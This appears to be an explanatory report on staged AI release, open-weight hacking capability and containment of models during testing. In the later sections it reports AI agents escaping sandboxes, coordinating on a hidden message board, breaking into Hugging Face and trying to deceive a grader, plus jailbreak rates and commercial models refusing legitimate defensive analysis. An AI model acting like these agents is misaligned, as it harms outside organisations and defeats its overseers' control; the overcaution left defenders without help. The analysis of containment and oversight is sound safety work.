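The longer lag that AISI found on networks may mean that open-weight models are further behind at sustaining an attack than at solving separate problems. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because AISI used few networks, but Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also suggests this. Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable. In two sets of longer challenges, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges.

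The real lag could be shorter than these figures, since AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models. An attacker who fine-tunes one might match a more recent closed model. The figures also come from models released before the largest recent advances in hacking. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would make the same advance on that schedule.

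Open-weight models that catch up with the leading models usually lack their safeguards. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

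### Learning from a competitor's answers

Hosted models can help open-weight developers catch up, because those developers can train their own models on a hosted model's answers. This is called distillation. They can first discard wrong answers, for example by running generated code to see whether it works. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for distillation by Chinese developers to copy better American models at a fraction of the cost.

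Distillation saves time because good worked examples are often harder to obtain than computing power. The original developer may have spent months learning how to make a model plan a long task, but a developer that copies the model can start from thousands of its successful plans. Suppose a competitor would need ten months to match a hosted model without copying it, including five to develop training methods and examples. If copying cuts those five months to one, the lag falls from ten months to six.

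It is hard to tell how much of the current lag is due to copying. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and nobody has confirmed the claim. Similar answers would be weak evidence for it, since a model could also learn them from the large amount of text by other companies' models already on the internet.

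A developer that hosts its model can slow copying by limiting accounts, watching for unusual patterns of questions and hiding the model's reasoning. Refusals should also keep the most dangerous answers out of the copier's training data. Refusals probably work better for weapons biology than for hacking, because a model that learns to find and fix bugs in ordinary code also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. The developer should therefore count the help its model's answers give to future open-weight models as part of the risk of a hosted launch, even though it can withdraw the hosted model.

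### The adaptation buffer

If a capability will eventually spread, the time before it does is valuable mainly for preparing defences. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls so quickly that governments can delay its spread only briefly without extremely invasive controls. Something that first requires one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

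Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast that a capability is coming and ends when the first open-weight model has it. People often start the buffer later, with the first hosted model that has the capability. In April 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to providing such help. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. For hacking, they could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security.

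Toner supports some attempts to slow the spread, such as keeping the best models private for months or years to lengthen the buffer. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute is more sceptical. It argues that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. This is a good reason not to depend on secrecy alone, but new defences take time to build, and a temporary chokepoint may be the only way to get that time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to controls on the models.

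Current delays can be very short. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to repair some urgent flaws, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals.

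Toner admits that even a well-used buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly. There would also be no lag if a new technique made already downloaded models much better at hacking.

To make the buffer usable, testers would have to forecast when a hosted model will first be able to carry out a particular attack, and when people will be able to do the same with a model they can download, fine-tune and afford to run. A hospital can prepare for a model that can take over a small network with no security staff, but a predicted benchmark score of 80% isn't specific enough for it to plan around.

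Testers also need to know why a model fails. On one of AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long attack going. If the problem was keeping the attack going, better software around the model might get it much further within weeks, but a missing hacking skill might require a new model.

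Suppose hospitals need 18 months to secure their networks, and an open-weight model usually follows the first hosted one after 5 months. The hospitals then have to start 13 months before any model can carry out the attack. If the forecast could be wrong by 6 months either way, they should start 19 months before the predicted date. Forecasts this far ahead may not be reliable enough, as AISI's mistaken prediction about its Zero Energy network suggests.

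## Releasing a model in steps

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can widen access gradually, from its own staff to a public download, and treat each step as a further test. More people use the model at each step, and some of them will try things the testers never thought of. Until outsiders hold the weights, the developer can respond to a bad result by going back a step.

Releasing a model in steps is a test only if some result would stop the next step. If every date is fixed in advance, the delay has no quasi-option value, because the developer can't act on what it learns in the meantime.

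### Five steps

| Step | What it can reveal | What should stop the process | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's own staff | What the model can do without safeguards and after malicious fine-tuning | A fine-tuned copy crosses the threshold for publishing weights (hosting may still be acceptable) | Everything, if the model stays contained |
| Selected outside testers | Attacks and uses the staff did not think of | A tester gets substantial help with a dangerous task | Access, but not what the testers have learned |
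| Hosted launch | New jailbreaks, unexpected uses, and how many people attempt misuse | Serious misuse that the developer cannot reliably block | The service, but not answers that people have saved |
| Weights for vetted holders | What skilled people can make of the model with their own data and tools | An altered copy proves dangerous, or a copy leaks | The copies, if every holder deletes them when asked |
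| Public download | What everyone else does with it | Nothing, because this is the last step | Only the download page |

Withdrawal works well up to the third step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss, because it is an open-weight model and people would have kept the copies they had downloaded.

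At the fourth step, withdrawing the model depends on other people. If each vetted holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five holders and about 39% with 50. Stability AI had planned to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

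Özcan and colleagues would still allow credentialed researchers to download some models that are too dangerous for the public, much as the UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict access to trusted users. They also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without receiving its weights. A sandbox seems better for most danger tests, since outside experts can fine-tune a copy that stays on the developer's machines. But the developer can see everything the experts do, and the experts may be unable to bring their own sensitive data.

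Another possible step is for the developer to let customers fine-tune the hosted model on almost any data and monitor what they do. *Open Technical Problems* points out that malicious users would have little reason to disguise their training data if the developer isn't blocking any. But they would also have little reason to use the service if they expect to download the weights a month later and train them in private.

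The developer's choice of testers can bias the results too. Testers may worry that they will lose early access next time if their report is unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore recommends a neutral board to decide who gets access during a staged release.

### GPT-2

The first well-known staged release was GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full one because of possible malicious uses. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI only switched from withholding the model to a "staged release" in May.

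Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the larger versions' writing was:

| Weights published in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last increase was small, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish the largest version. But *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up study which found that the largest version's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs rather than its average ones. A propagandist can generate fifty articles and publish the best, so the average score probably understated what the last step added.

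Another partner group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's writing about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

Meanwhile, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing, most with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

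In August, OpenAI had said that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the largest one, but neither did. OpenAI hadn't set a limit in advance, so it is hard to know what finding would have been bad enough. Withholding the model was also becoming less useful, because students at Brown University had published a similar model and other developers had released larger ones by November. OpenAI finished the sequence partly to give others a complete example to learn from.

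OpenAI did not follow the five steps in the table when it released GPT-2. It published weights at every stage, so it couldn't take back any version. This let it see some of what people did with downloaded weights, but only for models smaller and weaker than the one it had yet to release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let only selected users try their most capable models and kept the weights on servers the companies controlled.

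Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic explained that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026). The limited release was an example of defender-first access, in which the people who maintain important software get a dangerous capability early so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them.

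Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says over 40 others also received access and that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security standards before getting access.

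Anthropic learned from this step that finding flaws had become easy and that the slow part was now checking them, reporting them and getting the repairs installed. A test of the model alone could not have shown this. Finding ten thousand flaws does little to protect users until the repairs are installed. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. Assuming that means at least 200,000, the first 200 partners were at most 0.1% of them, although some maintain software that millions of people use.

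Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general access. It then developed the Claude Fable models, which have safeguards that block or limit risky work, and kept the Mythos versions for vetted users. After the US government ordered a suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable. It later restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval.

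By late 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic can therefore sell one model at two levels of risk, but only while it hosts both versions.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI already had a programme that gave vetted users more capable hacking tools. It began in February 2026, and by April it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, as The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports.

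In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

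OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected web browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

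OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the general version could do defensive work such as reviewing code but blocked attempts to write attacks. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers.

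OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was good enough for a hosted launch but would have been weak support for publishing the weights. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak independently has an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries ten has a 59% chance that at least one will work. Separate filters and account bans reduce that chance, but only while OpenAI hosts the model.

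OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around a hacking exercise instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own tests, Astra attacked outside software projects far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. Since Astra was still on OpenAI's servers, the company could respond to AISI's results by changing the monitoring or restricting access.

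### Commey's four policies

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models when defender-first access is better than the alternatives. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers will eventually get a substitute for a withheld model by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's answers or using a rival's release. Commey also assumes that defenders will get a substitute, but possibly later, because defenders such as hospitals don't steal weights.

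Each group has an acquisition rate, λ. If it is constant, then

chance of having a substitute by time t = 1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute anyway. Immediate publication gives the model to everyone, so what it adds at that date is

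added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. If q is 1 for both groups, publication adds 0.39 of a unit for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders. With Commey's own baseline values, 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders, the figures are 0.43 and 0.47, so the defenders' advantage nearly disappears.

A third group, opportunists, lacks the skill or money to find a substitute. Their rate is close to zero, so publication adds nearly a full unit of capability for them. This doesn't settle whether publication is harmful, because some people may do much more damage than others with the same capability.

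Commey scores each policy by adding up its benefits minus its harms over time, discounting later years, and then subtracting a one-time penalty for irreversibility. This penalty covers the expected losses from nobody being able to recall the weights. Commey counts ordinary misuse separately, as a harm that continues every year. The table shows the baseline results and how often each policy came out best when Commey varied 13 of the assumptions across 2,048 combinations.

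| Policy | Cost for irreversibility | Baseline result (higher is better) | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | 0 | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then weights with safeguards | 0.38, reduced for the delay | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Weights with safeguards at once | 0.38 | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Weights with minimal restrictions at once | 0.52 | −1.955 | 6.8% |

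Each policy does best under some assumptions. Hosted access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes, while minimally restricted weights do best when there is little misuse to deter. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey assumed and are not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for hosted access rose from 18.3% to 32.3% when he widened those ranges and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them.

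The high score for weights with safeguards depends on the baseline's seemingly optimistic assumption that safeguards anyone can remove still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release, so an opportunist can simply download one.

However, hosted access can fail defenders. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, commercial hosted models refused to analyse the real attack code because it looked like a hacking attempt. The company finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey suggests that important defenders keep their own vetted model for such emergencies, though it need not be one the public can download.

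### Whether defenders finish in time

For a defender-first period to work as intended, the selected defenders must install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the period lasts τ years, Commey's Proposition 5 gives the chance of this as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' acquisition rate. The first part is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the period ends.

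At a deployment rate of 2 a year, defenders take six months on average. With attackers at 0.95, the possible outcomes are:

| Length of the period | Defenders deploy first | Attackers get a substitute first | Neither happens before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| One year | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| No limit | 68% | 32% | 0% |

A longer delay helps at first but can't raise the chance above 68%, because attackers win the race in the other 32% of cases. Faster deployment helps more. At Commey's baseline rate of 2.5 a year, the chance is 60% with a six-month delay and at most 72% with a longer one.

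The attackers' rate may be too low for hacking, because AISI measured a lag of only 4 to 7 months for open-weight models. If attackers took six months on average to find a substitute, defenders deploying at a rate of 2 a year would have a 43% chance of success in a six-month period, and no more than a 50% chance however long the period. Commey warns against treating the lag between models as the time a particular attacker needs, since some attackers will be slower to use a new model and others may steal one sooner.

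These chances are also for one representative defender. Even with no attackers, only 63% of defenders working at that rate would finish within six months, so about 74 out of 200 organisations would still be unprotected when the weights came out.

All the rates are assumptions, as Commey says, and nobody has measured them. In the model, attackers and defenders also find substitutes independently, which leaves out events that supply both at once, such as a rival's open-weight release. A constant rate makes a substitute as likely to appear in the first week as in the tenth month, which doesn't fit a capability that only one company has so far.

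The model leaves out learning, which is its most serious omission for a developer that wants to learn from each step. The developer commits to the publication date at the start and can't cancel if the defenders discover that the AI model is more dangerous than expected. The analysis therefore doesn't count what the defender-first period might reveal as a benefit.

The policy gets credit for postponing the irreversible loss. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year, so the baseline's best period of 1.72 years reduces the loss from 0.38 to about 0.21. That reduction of 0.17 is larger than the policy's lead of 0.045 over immediate publication with safeguards. If the loss counted in full whenever it occurred, a period of that length would score about −1.24 and rank below immediate publication with safeguards. People who think a pandemic in two years is nearly as bad as one today should therefore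 put little weight on the baseline ranking.

### What a quiet hosted period shows

Suppose a developer has hosted a model for six months without a serious incident and now wants to publish the weights. The model had its safeguards the whole time, so the lack of serious incidents is less reassuring than it may seem.

In an invented example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, 50 people a year would use the published weights to attempt a serious attack, each with a 10% chance of success, so about five attacks a year would succeed. On the hosted service, half of these people don't try because the developer might identify them, and the safeguards stop 98% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. That leaves 0.05 successful attacks a year. A dangerous model would then have a 97.5% chance of completing six months on the hosted service without a successful attack, while a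 safe model would always do so. Six months without a successful attack would therefore lower the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 19.6%.

Better safeguards make the hosted launch safer but the quiet period less informative. Extending that period helps very little. In this example, even ten quiet years would lower the chance of danger only to about 13%.

Many developers allow far less time than that. Moonshot began hosting its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that substantial research on a model's effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Eleven days may be enough to find faults that ordinary users run into, but most attackers would hardly have started. Attackers who know the weights are coming can also wait until they are published.

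The developer can learn more from the attempts it blocked than from the absence of incidents. Suppose the filters stopped 400 requests for help with an attack. Staff can give the same requests to a maliciously fine-tuned copy in a secure environment and ask experts how many of the answers would have worked. If 60 would have, the absence of incidents depended on the filters, and the developer should not publish the weights. If none would have, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the success rate for such requests, provided they were independent and the experts judged them correctly. Unlike the absence of incidents, this result is evidence about the altered weights. But it covers only people who were willing to ask on a service that keeps records, which probably excludes the most careful attackers.

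## Lasting harm during testing and internal use

While only a developer's own staff use a model, the developer can undo everything, provided the model stays contained. In 2026, several models escaped containment and reached other organisations' computers while testers were measuring how dangerous the models were, so the testing caused some of the harm.

### Why a test before launch can come too late

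In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that centre on testing before launch. Carmakers and toymakers can rely on such testing because their products mainly endanger customers. A powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, before its developer has announced it. Thieves may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly while it is still in training.

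METR also points out that training a model is much harder to reverse than using one. A company can end internal use by switching the model off, but someone can still steal the weights. Suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year and the company finishes training six months before the planned launch. By the time it runs its final tests, there is already a 2.5% chance that the weights have been stolen. If the tests find a danger and the company cancels the launch but keeps the weights, the chance of theft reaches about 23% after five years. To reduce that risk, the company has to delete the weights or guard them better.

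Staff may use a model for months before its release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that hacked its way onto the internet and publicly posted its benchmark results, which staff had told it to keep private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use, but apparently did not tell the public about the incident until at least ten weeks later. Transformer also warns that a model writing code for its successor could spoil experiments in small ways that researchers would struggle to notice.

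METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to secure the weights of existing models before building more powerful ones. It still considered tests before launch necessary. Forecasting is probably the least dependable part of this plan, so a company should have its security ready earlier than the forecast requires.

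Companies have since adopted parts of the argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September 2026, when it rated Astra, so the rule did not yet apply to any model during that summer's accidents. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that developers should have to document a leading model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning.

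Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to better protect its weights. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number doesn't show how many weaknesses remain.

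### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company never intended to release the research model. A rule that required tests only before launch would therefore not have covered that model.

OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models to hack, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to contact other agents or reach the internet. But the agents could install software through a shared service, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for one another and get online.

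In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

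Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic grader would also check their method, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. The grader didn't check the method, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

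The two investigations disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the grader worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. It might have helped more to let agents report that a task was impossible and to give them credit when they were correct.

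The behaviour also began before the test. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded some of these attempts. A danger test on the finished model could reveal this behaviour, but only after the agents had used the same methods on OpenAI's training systems.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet.
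- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking evaluation. The people on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the shared service fail. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.
- On 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, another alert led OpenAI to investigate.

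*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The June alert had reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they did not understand how serious the activity was. More alerts of the same kind might not have helped without a rule to stop the test if there was evidence of an escape.

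### What anyone could undo

Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 122 runs of its hacking tests, or about one for every six runs, although a single run may account for several actions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said the AISI incidents were separate from its own.

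| Incident | What people could reverse | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI could stop the agents and lock away the research model's weights. Hugging Face could replace passwords and rebuild servers. | Agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset does not recover copies that others may have made. |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | Anthropic could correct the settings. The organisations could close the accounts and remove the package. | The package had already run, and removing it does not take back anything the models had read. |
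| AISI's runs on the live internet | AISI could end the runs and cut the connection. | Outside computers had already received whatever the models sent. |

None of these incidents came close to the usual threshold for extreme risk, which is thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Most of the damage seems repairable, though repairing it burdens organisations that had not agreed to take part. The outcome most like publishing weights would be an agent copying its own weights to a computer outside the company. According to Transformer, leading researchers who work on controlling AI are trying to prevent this. If it happened during a test, the developer would have unintentionally and irreversibly released the model.

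### When a test question is broken

A broken question in an ordinary benchmark of written questions normally produces only a wrong score, and the organisers can remove the question, recalculate the scores and publish a correction. If all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks were impossible, a model that did not cheat could score no more than 78%. In July, tasks with the same kind of fault also gave hundreds of agents a reason to attack another company, and correcting the scores could not undo the harm.

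Even a capability benchmark can be dangerous if it gives a persistent model tools. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents was filling in a spreadsheet during training and could not open the online files it needed, so it tried to break into the shared software service to get them. It failed, but a developer that isolated only its hacking tests would have missed this attempt. Any test in which a model can run programs needs some containment, even if the task is office work.

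### Testing the container first

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new setup for training and testing its leading models offline. One barrier limits what an agent may do inside its sandbox, another separates the sandbox from the computer it runs on, and a third cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these barriers. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate.

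It makes sense to check containment for holes before a dangerous test rather than discover them during it. But by the rule of three, 300 attempts without an escape would still allow up to about 100 escapes among the 10,000 agents that OpenAI has used together on one mathematics problem. Even one escape may be too many, because the July agents passed their discoveries on to others.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents. Another escape on 20 September supports their view. An OpenAI agent training on a search task found a gap in the internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*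 reports that the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to the model. Before producing each output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the output ends at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop, and that every job loses access if Control Room fails. Researchers don't have to build a stop button into their own programs, which change too often to be reliable.

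The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. In the September case, an automatic stop could still have left the agent online for almost 16 minutes, nearly all of it before the monitoring system detected the problem. A faster switch would save little of that time, so OpenAI would gain more from faster detection. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of a research job may keep running after the model stops. A program the agent has already started might therefore continue.

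Outside organisations that may be affected also need a warning. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told the company where it had come from. If testers had notified Hugging Face as soon as they saw an agent using passwords belonging to Hugging Face users, the company could have blocked those accounts earlier. Before a dangerous test begins, testers could agree on emergency contacts with the organisations most likely to be affected and give whoever is on call permission to use them.

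### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, arranges these measures in three stages. A safety review of the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage. The table draws on a detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Checks | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
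| Research | Isolated systems without live internet | Approved safety case for jobs that run agents | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's code and internal systems | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning | The model's own behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and their systems | More safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of alerts from internal use | The model's own behaviour, filters and later investigation of misuse |

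The review before internal deployment may matter more than the one before launch, because internal deployment moves the model from an isolated system to one with internet access and the company's source code. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk. It says it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone during research. OpenAI depends much more on that behaviour during internal deployment, so the tests between the two stages have to justify the added reliance.

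OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Two internal bodies provide oversight: the Safety Advisory Group may examine each decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The three stages depend on OpenAI keeping control of the model after launch, because the last one relies partly on finding abusive customers and closing their accounts. A developer that wanted to publish weights would need a further review that excluded those protections.

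### Which claims outsiders have checked

The July break-in has the best outside confirmation. Hugging Face reported it before OpenAI had connected the activity to OpenAI's agents, and later published its own investigation. The security company CrowdStrike also checked OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had brought it in as an adviser.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them for the assessment, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential information from their report. Because they had so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They confirmed the scale of the message board and the attack, but did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings,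 its response or its planned repairs.

Most of the evidence for the newer safeguards comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent measurements of the 35-second limit, and no figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms. Press reports on the three stages repeat OpenAI's description and do not confirm that the reviews work.

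This may change under agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI would notice a model working against it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The four firms have not yet published their first reports under the agreements.

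### What isolation costs

OpenAI allowed the shared software service because some tasks needed it. According to the technical report, the company's controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Testing a model without access to the internet, new software or other agents is safer, but an attacker will give it all three. An artificial setting also makes it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

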